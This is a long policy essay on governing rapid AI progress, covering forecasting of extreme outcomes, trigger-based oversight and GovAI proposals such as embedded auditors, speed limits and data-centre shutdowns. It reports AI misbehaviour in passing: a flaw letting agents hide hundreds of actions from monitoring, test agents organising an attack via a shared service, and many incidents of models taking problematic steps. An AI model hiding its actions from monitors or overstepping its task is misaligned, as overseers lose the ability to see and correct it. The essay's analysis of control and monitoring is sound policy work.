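Many existing laws apply to AI without any update. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a machine writes the message, and people can often sue over a dangerous product whatever technology it uses. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to the chatbot's processing of Italian users' data under a European privacy law that had applied since 2018. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times) reports that when the EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images took effect, the Commission used an older law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta whether tools for making such images were available through their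 services. Existing administrative systems can save time too. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have.

General laws work best when officials can identify who is responsible and can reach them. They work less well against an anonymous attacker abroad, or when nobody can tell whether a developer, a customer or an agent's instructions caused the harm. Most also apply after the damage is done, which is acceptable for a faulty product that a company can recall but much less so for an attack on a power network.

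Emergency powers can shorten the delay further. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator used powers it already had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. It took another 20 months to clear the aircraft to fly again, but passengers were safe from that fault in the meantime. A regulator could suspend an AI service that a company runs on its own computers, but it could not recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Emergency powers also work only if someone notices the danger in time, and governments may keep restrictions longer than necessary.

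Acting too early also has drawbacks. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, so companies that had prepared for the first version had to prepare again. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies mainly on notices and that EPIC, a privacy group, thinks it removes important safety and testing requirements. People who considered the first version too burdensome may see the change as a correction.

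Rules that slow adoption could cost much more, because patients and workers would wait longer for useful products. Schruers' trade group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it does not establish the cost of any particular safety rule. For example, requiring companies to report serious incidents probably slows adoption far less than requiring approval for every new product.

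### Whether attackers adopt slowly too

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for cyberattacks because attackers avoid many of the things that slow ordinary organizations. A hospital needs a reliable system, trained staff, approval from its managers and someone to accept liability. A criminal does not need a regulator's permission and can use a tool that fails 99 times out of 100 if each attempt takes little time and money.

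Some attackers have adopted AI tools within months of their release. Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. By that autumn, the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the campaign against about 30 targets had built what Goemans and colleagues describe as a complex attack system around it. The group was well funded, so this case does not show how quickly ordinary criminals adopt such tools.

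Many criminals may be slow to adopt AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses, and a gang that makes money with an old method has little reason to replace it. Companies also restrict access to their strongest models. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals' use of AI-generated content for scams and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common it is. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether attackers adopt AI faster or slower than ordinary companies do.

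Slow adoption by most attackers would offer little protection if AI greatly increased what a few could do. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each attack one company a week. If 50 of them adopt AI and each then attacks 50 companies a week, the total rises from 1,000 to 3,450, although 95% of the groups have changed nothing. By comparison, if 5% of hospitals became twice as productive, total output would rise by only 5%. Most of the extra attacks might fail, and the groups might compete for the same victims, but the average rate of adoption would not show how much attacks had increased.

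Slow adoption can protect ordinary companies in one respect. A company that has not given AI agents access to its email cannot lose data from it through a hijacked agent. But the same caution delays automated defences. If attackers adopt new tools within six months and a hospital takes three years to approve automatic patching, the hospital will spend two and a half years defending against those tools with its old patching process.

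## Forecasting extreme outcomes instead of the median

A rule that takes three years to write may come too late, depending on what AI can do when the rule takes effect. Forecasters usually summarise their view of future capabilities with a median, which doesn't show how far from it the outcome might land. Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their median for a dangerous capability, but one puts a 2% chance on its arrival before 2030 and the other 25%. A regulator who needs until 2030 to train inspectors might accept a 2% risk of being late, but few would accept 25%.

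An outcome can be extreme because a capability arrives early, because progress is fast or because the harm is large, and these need separate forecasts. A capability that arrives in 2028 and then barely improves for ten years leaves institutions time to adapt. If it arrives in 2045 and five years' worth of progress follows in six months, institutions have longer to prepare but much less time to react. The harm also depends on defences, so even very fast progress might do little damage where critical systems have good backups.

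### How feedback creates a tail

Modest uncertainty about the loop gain, the strength of one trip round the feedback loop, becomes very large uncertainty about growth. Suppose that researchers and chips from outside the loop would raise algorithmic efficiency at a steady rate by themselves. Feedback then adds the loop gain times the total growth rate. If the elasticities stay constant:

growth = outside growth + loop gain × growth

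growth × (1 − loop gain) = outside growth

growth = outside growth × 1 / (1 − loop gain)

The growth multiplier is 1 / (1 − loop gain). At a loop gain of 0.6 it is 2.5, so outside inputs that alone would produce 20% growth a year produce 50% instead. The sum of the successive passes through the loop, 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., is also 2.5.

The table is an illustration, with five invented loop gains that are all equally likely.

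| Loop gain | Growth multiplier | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 66% |

The median multiplier is 2.5 and the mean is about 6.1, two thirds of which comes from the last row. Averaging the five loop gains first would give 0.59, close to the tentative estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, and a multiplier of only 2.4. If the highest loop gain were 0.98 instead of 0.95, the mean would double to about 12 and the median would stay the same. Nobody can currently measure loop gain well enough to tell 0.95 from 0.98.

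The formula works only for loop gains below one, because it assumes that growth settles at a steady rate. It divides by zero at a gain of exactly one, and at 1.2 it gives −5, which would mean that hiring researchers makes AI worse. At gains of one or more, growth has no steady rate and keeps rising for as long as the elasticities hold.

The formula can also mislead when the loop gain is just below one, because growth then takes so long to settle. If each trip around the loop took six months, growth would need about 22 years to reach 90% of its final rate at a loop gain of 0.95, compared with about two and a half years at 0.6. The elasticities would probably change long before 22 years had passed.

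Physical limits on the speed of improvement rule out the most extreme outcomes. If chip shortages or training time kept the multiplier below 10, the mean in the table would fall from 6.1 to 4.1. A limit on total improvement would eventually stop progress but wouldn't slow it before then. If efficiency could double only ten more times, those doublings would take ten years at one a year, but six months with a multiplier of 20. Such a limit would do little to help an institution that needs a year to respond.

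### Current forecasts and what they measure

Most published forecasts are about arrival dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's April and May views on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercial system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

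The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance moves the median to the late 2050s, but this is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

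The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called an automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In the group's next update, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the forecasting model's distribution was too confident and widened it.

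Users of the forecasting site Metaculus answer two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system to pass a short list of tests, while the harder one also requires it to assemble a complicated model car.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probabilities or median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel, spring 2026 | AGI, strict definition | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100 |
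| Superforecasters on the panel, spring 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 80% by 2100; median 2047 if it arrives by then |
| Halstead, mid-2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |

The rows contradict one another less than their dates suggest, because the milestones differ so much. An AI company could stop needing human programmers long before AI outperformed the best lawyers and accountants. Even similar definitions can produce very different dates. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year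 gap probably reflects the questions' wording more than beliefs about technology.

A forecast's dates also depend on the conditions it assumes. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, so its dates should be earlier than those its members actually expect.

A planner who looks only at the range of experts' median forecasts would also miss how uncertain each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

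Survey questions can also fail to measure probability. Critics noticed that the panel's first survey had asked experts what share of panellists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the world in 2030. The institute had reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, a mistake that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out. If every expert were certain that 23% of panellists would choose one scenario and 77% another, the average answer for the first would be 23%, but its probability of being the most popular choice would be zero. The institute corrected the wording.

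Far fewer forecasts cover how fast AI will progress. The clearest is the August 2025 study mentioned earlier, on the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. For harm, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) collected many risk estimates under specific scenarios of AI progress. Comparing a forecaster's answers across scenarios partly isolates the extra risk from fast progress. A single estimate would mix the forecaster's view of how fast AI will progress with their view of its dangers.

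### Why arrival dates have a long late tail

One of the AI Futures Project's methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

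| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic staff estimated in a survey | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

These plausible changes bring the date forward by at most eight months but push it back by as much as 23 months. A distribution built from such inputs has a long late tail. The AI Futures Project also expects a long tail because computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years, so any progress still needed then will take longer. Both the early and the late tail matter to a government, because a programme built for 2028 may have to keep its staff and funding until 2040.

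### How past forecasts turned out

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to predict risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, so neither expertise in a subject nor a strong record of forecasting other subjects gave a clear advantage.

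Both groups badly underestimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One surprise does not prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. The result still favours the experts' forecast, which gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

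Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that panellists had been underestimating progress on benchmarks. In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

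AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A forecaster can therefore be right about a technology and wrong about how society reacts to it, which is a problem for anyone trying to predict harm.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a feedback loop that leads from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. Many readers took it as its authors' best guess. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario places it in early 2027.

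The scenario was therefore in the fast part of its authors' forecast distributions. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have so far moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which metrics it uses and how it combines them. Some specific predictions also failed, including one that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Overall, the record suggests that mainstream panels have expected too little progress in capability, while the best-known fast scenario was somewhat too fast.

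### Planning with scenarios

Some planners describe scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives UK officials five scenarios built from six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it. In the slow scenarios, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the middle ones, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the fastest, called Take-Off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The original 2023 version began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes. Analysts removed combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

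The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and ask how it would perform in each. A plan to retrain office workers over five years, for example, might work well in the two slow scenarios but come too late in Take-Off. The method can reveal such weaknesses even if nobody agrees on how likely each scenario is. Experts chose the scenarios partly for variety, so having five of them does not mean each has a 20% chance.

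The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, takes a similar approach. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns them no probabilities and concludes that the evidence is too weak to discount any of them. Its evidence ends in October 2025, and later events have weakened the stalled case, in which AI systems in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. If The Information's reporting is right, current systems can already finish tasks that take people a working week. Progress could still stall, but probably at a higher level.

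A break-even probability can help a planner decide how much to spend on preparing for the fast scenario, Take-Off. A preparation that costs 10 million and would prevent losses of 2 billion in Take-Off is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off exceeds 0.5%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 20% can still agree to buy it. If it cost 200 million, the break-even chance would be 10%, and only the officials who put the chance at 20% would have reason to buy it.

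### Fat tails and their critics

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known case for giving extreme outcomes special weight in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument depends on the difference between thin and fat tails. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is five times as tall as average. Insurance losses have a fatter tail, so a single hurricane can cost more than all the other storms of a decade.

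In a hypothetical example, a loss of 1 billion has a 10% chance each year, a loss of 2 billion has a 5% chance, a loss of 4 billion has a 2.5% chance, and so on. Each size adds 100 million to the expected annual loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If the chance instead fell by two-thirds with each doubling in size, the total would never exceed 300 million. A few years of data on small losses could easily be too little to distinguish the two cases.

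The growth multiplier can have the same kind of tail. If every loop gain between zero and one is equally likely, the chance of a multiplier above 10 is 10%, and the chance of one above 100 is 1%. The median is 2 and the mean is infinite. Capping the multiplier at 20 lowers the mean to 4.0, and capping it at 100 gives a mean of 5.6. The level of any physical limit therefore affects the mean, even if the multiplier is very unlikely to reach it.

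Weitzman also showed how uncertainty about a model makes extreme outcomes more likely. If a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the chance of landing more than 5 above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 10% chance that the analyst has misjudged the spread and it is really 3, the chance rises to about 1 in 210, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possible misjudgment.

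Weitzman combined a fat tail with the assumption that losing the last of one's income is infinitely bad. Under these assumptions, the expected harm from climate change has no limit, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend spending almost anything to avoid it. He took this as a warning that the analysis depends heavily on how it treats extremes, not as literal spending advice.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the dread of ruin is unlimited. People accept small risks of death every day, so their dread seems to have limits. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of avoiding ruin is limited, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Society also faces several possible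 catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each.

These criticisms refute the claim that a fat tail alone justifies extreme measures, but they don't refute Weitzman's point about ignorance. That point applies strongly to AI because nobody has a long record from which to estimate the spread of outcomes. Some in the climate debate also reply that people can learn as the planet warms and change course. That reply works less well for a capability that might grow eightfold during a one-year delay.

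### Separating the story from the odds

Fat-tail reasoning cannot identify which catastrophes to include in the calculation. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to fill that gap by combining written scenarios with insurance pricing. They want to avoid the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

Their model is an exercise under a US terrorism insurance law. The Treasury sends insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened, such as the release of radioactive material in central Atlanta on a particular morning, and asks for their estimated losses. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimate its yearly probability and its cost. The agency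 adds the result to the losses already on record, publishes the story and the estimate, and starts again with a new story. In simplified form:

expected yearly loss = recorded frequency × average recorded loss + estimated frequency × estimated loss of the imagined event

Suppose the record shows four incidents a year that cost 10 million each, and the underwriters imagine an attack that would cost 5 billion and give it a 2% chance each year. The expected yearly loss is 40 million + 100 million = 140 million. An analyst who relies on the record would report 40 million. If that analyst had a 30% chance of thinking of the attack anyway, the estimate would fall short by 70 million on average.

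Carpenter and colleagues derive this shortfall mathematically, but they measure it against the underwriters' own estimate, which could be wrong. If the real chance of the attack were 0.2%, the true expected loss would be 50 million, and the analyst who never imagined the attack would be much closer to it than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that imagined losses cannot be checked against reality. In their main treatment of this problem, they assume that the errors average out to zero, which would not hold if all the underwriters had read the same frightening reports.

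The method is attractive mainly because the person who writes the story does not set the odds. A writer has to make a catastrophe seem possible, while an underwriter can read the same story and conclude that it is very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues also consider "hyperanxiety", in which the underwriters overestimate a disaster so badly that a regulator delays or bans a technology without good reason. The separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Insurers have long experience with fires and car crashes, but nobody has much practice pricing AI catastrophes.

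A detailed story about a disaster has some value whatever probability an underwriter gives it, because it shows at which step somebody could stop the disaster. If OpenAI's on-call staff had read a story about test agents using a shared service to organise an attack, they might have stopped the test in June 2026.

### Objections to planning for the tail

Vivid detail can make an event seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was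 0.47%, although every outcome that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. *AI 2027* has the same problem. If a story has ten details that each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%.

The bias is real, but people can also make the opposite mistake. When asked about "a suspension of relations", they may not think of an invasion and so give an estimate that is too low, which the story then corrects. An analyst can guard against both mistakes by asking readers for the probability of the general event before they read the story and again afterwards. The second estimate should be higher only if the story revealed a way the event could happen that the reader had missed.

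Tail estimates are hard to check because the events are rare. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, the chance of going 20 years without one is 82%. At 3% a year, the chance is still 54%. Going 20 years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1.

A large set of estimates is easier to test than a single one. Suppose underwriters give 100 different catastrophes a 1% chance each per year. They should expect about one a year, and if the events are independent, five years without any would have less than a 1% chance. That would show that the estimates were too high overall, but not which ones. The test also requires the scenarios to describe separate events, because an agency that adds together its estimates for ten versions of the same attack counts one risk ten times.

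Forecasting methods can agree because they share assumptions. The AI Futures Project estimates the arrival of an automated coder from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and all three give similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had taken the reasonable precaution of guessing the inputs separately, without working out the dates they implied.

But the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into one model of how computing power and research produce progress. If that model is wrong, every method can be wrong in the same direction. If each method had a typical error of 12 months, averaging three independent methods would cut the error to about 7 months. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, it would fall only to about 11. Halstead cut the figure for January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes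 in the model. Both are sensible responses. Lifland also seems to have been right to keep his median at 2030 when the old model gave December 2028.

Overreaction can also cause extreme harm. A ban might delay a medicine that would have saved millions of people, or push development towards companies with weaker safety practices. Suppose a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 billion has a 1% chance each year, and a ban would halve that chance. The expected benefit is 5 billion a year. If the ban costs 3 billion in lost products and has a 2% chance of causing another disaster costing 200 billion, its expected cost is 7 billion, so a planner who considered only the first catastrophe would wrongly choose the ban.

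This objection supports analysing more tails, because returning to the median would also hide the ban's risks. But it weakens any argument that treats intervention as the safe choice. Extreme possibilities justify a measure only if it reduces more risk than it creates, and reversible measures have an advantage because officials can correct mistakes.

### Forecasts that can soon be scored

The panel's prediction for METR's 80% time horizon can be scored when 2026 ends. The horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by December, more than three times the experts' median. METR's estimates depend on which tasks it uses, so whoever scores the forecast has to specify which version of the task set counts.

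Half of all outcomes should fall above the median, so a result above it would not by itself show that the panel was wrong. A result above nearly every panellist's 95th percentile would be much stronger evidence that the panel had given too little weight to fast progress. Panels should therefore publish the whole distribution, so that later readers can see whether an outcome fell within the range the forecasters thought plausible.

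The AI Futures Project's survey for 2026 also covers benchmark scores, company revenue, uplift and public opinion, so its results can again show whether forecasters predict technology better than its social effects. The fast scenario can be tested in mid-2027, when an automated coder would arrive if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Halstead's 60% estimate for January 2030 will take longer to check.

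All of these forecasts concern capability and its use. Panels could also test forecasts of harm in the near term by asking about smaller events, such as the number of AI incidents that cost more than 100 million in a given year. The results would show whether people who estimate the risk of catastrophe can predict the smaller harms that can already be observed, though they could not confirm estimates for a catastrophe a thousand times as large.

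## Oversight designed for fast change

Officials who can't tell which forecast is right can still decide in advance what they will do when a particular measurement reaches a particular level. Such a trigger has to come before the danger, because the response takes time. Suppose officials judge that AI systems become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled human work, and that their response needs a year to take effect. Turning round the formula for growth during a delay gives the latest safe trigger:

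trigger = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year, so the trigger has to be about 49 hours. If it doubles every four months, the trigger falls to 20 hours, and if it doubles every three months, to 10 hours.

Officials have to pick a trigger before they know how fast the horizon will grow. The table compares the day their response would take effect with the day the horizon reaches 160 hours.

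| Trigger | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 hours | On time | 5 months late | 7 months late |
| 20 hours | 9 months early | On time | 3 months late |
| 10 hours | 16 months early | 4 months early | On time |

Nobody has shown that danger begins at 160 hours. But if recent models can finish tasks that take people a 40-hour working week, as The Information reported, they may already have passed the two lower triggers. Growth from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, so a year-long response that began now would finish before models reach 160 hours only if each doubling took at least six months.

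The trigger has to be set even lower if measurements come late. If a company uses a model internally for three months before anyone outside measures it, the response effectively takes 15 months, and the trigger has to drop from 20 hours to 12. The trigger also has to be lower if growth speeds up after it is reached. If the next three doublings took four, three and two months, the horizon would go from 20 hours to 160 in nine months.

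### Paying for false alarms

Earlier triggers will more often set off unnecessary responses. If progress stalled at 30 hours, triggers at 10 and 20 hours would both have raised false alarms, but a trigger at 49 hours would not have.

Measurement errors cause false alarms too. Suppose tests put a model with a true horizon of 10 hours above 20 hours one time in 40. If officials test 20 such models, the chance that at least one sets off the 20-hour trigger by mistake is about 40%. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the result would cut that chance to about 1%, though a second test built from the same flawed tasks might repeat the error.

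How many false alarms officials can tolerate depends on what the response costs and how easily they can undo it. Asking companies for monthly instead of quarterly reports might cost a few million a year, and officials could drop the request at any time, so it could be worthwhile even if 19 out of 20 alarms were false. A halt to training that cost 1 billion a month would need much better evidence. A false alarm would cost 2 billion if officials could lift the halt after two months, but 36 billion if they needed a new law that took three years to pass.

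A response that is both slow and expensive is therefore the hardest to plan, because it has to be triggered early, when the expense is hardest to justify. Officials can often split such a response into cheap preparation and an expensive final step. Suppose that a halt to training requires 50 weeks to hire inspectors and write the legal orders, then two weeks to carry out. With a four-month doubling time, the preparation could start at 20 hours and the halt itself could wait until about 147 hours. In practice, officials would want a wider margin because the measurements are so uncertain.

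Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend a graded approach of this kind. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to set capability thresholds in advance and keep several options open, from reduced functionality to full shutdown. Agreeing on the threshold early also avoids an argument during the emergency. Experts at the July 2025 workshop of CSET, a Georgetown University centre, drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence about automated research, and a committee split in the same way might never agree on when to act.

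### Five proposals

The September 2026 policy paper from GovAI contains the most detailed recent proposals for governing automated AI research. Its more than 20 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who took part in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The paper offers policymakers options but doesn't specify most of the numbers, so the speeds in the table are rough estimates.

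| Proposal | Measurement | Who acts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded auditors | Research practices, safety tests and incidents inside the company | Accredited private auditors or a government body | Days, if auditors can report without the company's permission |
| Reported indicators | AI's share of research, the pace of progress and the split of research spending | Companies report and a regulator responds | Weeks to months |
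| Limits on the speed of capability growth | The rise in capability over a fixed period | A regulator sets the limit and companies delay training or use | Months |
| Shutdown options | Which AI research is running in which data centre | The company or the data-centre operator, perhaps on a government order | Minutes, once someone decides |
| Emergency plans | Signs of a particular crisis, such as loss of control over an AI system | Governments, together with companies | Hours to days, if they have rehearsed |

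#### Auditors inside the company

Embedded auditors could notice an acceleration while the models behind it are still internal. GovAI compares them with the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, and with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

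A pilot at OpenAI suggests that auditors can find problems the company has missed. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the patches by late October, and an audit is incomplete unless auditors can insist on checking repairs.

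Auditors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades that OCC examiners had failed to investigate, even though some of them worked inside the bank. A US Senate inquiry later found that the bank had withheld information from them. AI auditors would face the same difficulty, and many would come from the small group of people who might soon want a job at an AI company. A regulator could reduce the risk by choosing the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on all the companies and regularly rotating them between companies. These measures would help little if the companies could decide which records the auditors see.

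#### Indicators that companies report

GovAI finds that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. It wants standard figures on how much of the research is done by AI, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide research spending between people, chips for experiments, and chips for running AI systems that do research.

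Data on the spending split would fill one of the largest gaps in the estimate of the loop gain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that at least half of research spending would have to go on running AI systems before the loop gain reached one. A regulator who needed a year to respond, and who expected that share to double within a year, would therefore set the trigger at about 25%. The 50% figure rests on rough estimates, so it is a poor basis for an expensive response but good enough for deciding when to send in more auditors.

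Once a figure has consequences, companies have a reason to define it favourably. If a rule took effect when AI led half of a company's research, the company could have a manager briefly approve each result and count the work as led by a person. Auditors would need to check a sample of cases against the original records. Reporting spending, staff time and the pace of progress together would also help, because it is harder to disguise all three than just one.

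A regulator could easily receive too much information as well. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm. A regulator with 40 staff couldn't read them all, let alone investigate them.

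Reporting rules could favour the largest companies, which can afford compliance departments and may help to write the rules. To address this, GovAI proposes reserving the strictest requirements for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or above some threshold of research ability, which would spare most newcomers. Confidential reports to the government and auditors would also protect trade secrets better than public ones, but the public would then have to trust people it can't check.

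#### A speed limit

GovAI's summary of the paper includes a proposal for "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth". For example, a regulator might allow the best score on a capability index to rise by 10 points a year instead of the recent 14 to 15. A company that reached the limit in August would have to wait until January to train or use a stronger system.

The limit could be no more reliable than the index used to measure capability. A ten-point rise might reflect a harmless gain in mathematics one year and a dangerous gain in hacking the next. A company could also keep its best model away from the tests, or improve an approved model with better tools, so enforcing the limit would require auditors inside the company.

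A domestic limit also helps rivals abroad. Suppose a company is six months ahead of an unrestricted foreign rival and the limit halves its pace. The rival would catch up after 12 months. The limit would give the company's country up to a year to prepare, and after that the most capable system would belong to someone outside its control. Because of this objection, a long-lasting limit makes little sense without an international agreement, although a short limit might.

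Slower progress could hurt defenders too. GovAI expects attack and defence to keep pace with each other more easily in cybersecurity, where software does much of the work on both sides, than in biology. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. So the objection is strongest in cybersecurity, but it is weaker than it sounds even there, because open-source maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to repair and would lose little if next year's model arrived six months late. Companies that can repair their own code within days would lose more.

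#### Stopping work in a data centre

GovAI also wants governments, data-centre operators and AI companies to develop ways to pause specific AI research workloads. Stopping a known workload takes minutes, but finding the right one may take much longer because an operator who rents out chips usually can't see whether a customer is training a model or running a chatbot.

The power to stop a competitor's research is dangerous. GovAI itself warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A law could apply the same published trigger to every company above a certain size, and make each order to stop research expire after two weeks unless a court extended it. These limits would slow abuse more than they slowed an emergency response, because an order would not need court approval for its first two weeks.

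An automatic stop would be faster but could fail together with the system that triggers it. Suppose an automated monitor misses one dangerous run in 100 and a human reviewer misses one in ten. Together they miss only one in 1,000 if they work independently, but at least one in 100 if the reviewer sees only the runs that the monitor flags. A flaw like the one METR and Redwood found, which could hide an agent's actions, would disable both the monitor and the automatic stop. A person should be able to start a shutdown without the monitor, for example because a data centre's power use looks wrong. GovAI's proposal to run some systems on networks with no outside connection adds protection that works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

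Some researchers hope to have AI do the safety research as well. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) objects to fully automating that work. He argues that building the final automated safety researcher would be the last safety work people did, so the system would have to be able to find and correct any mistake in it by itself. He still thinks it is better to start with help from AI than without it.

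#### Emergency plans

An emergency plan sets out in advance who can order a shutdown, whom they call first and what they do if that person doesn't answer. GovAI suggests writing separate plans for labour-market shocks, geopolitical instability and loss of control, and rehearsing them in war games. Plans take little effort to write and don't have to be carried out if the alarm turns out to be false, so work on them can be triggered earlier than any other measure.

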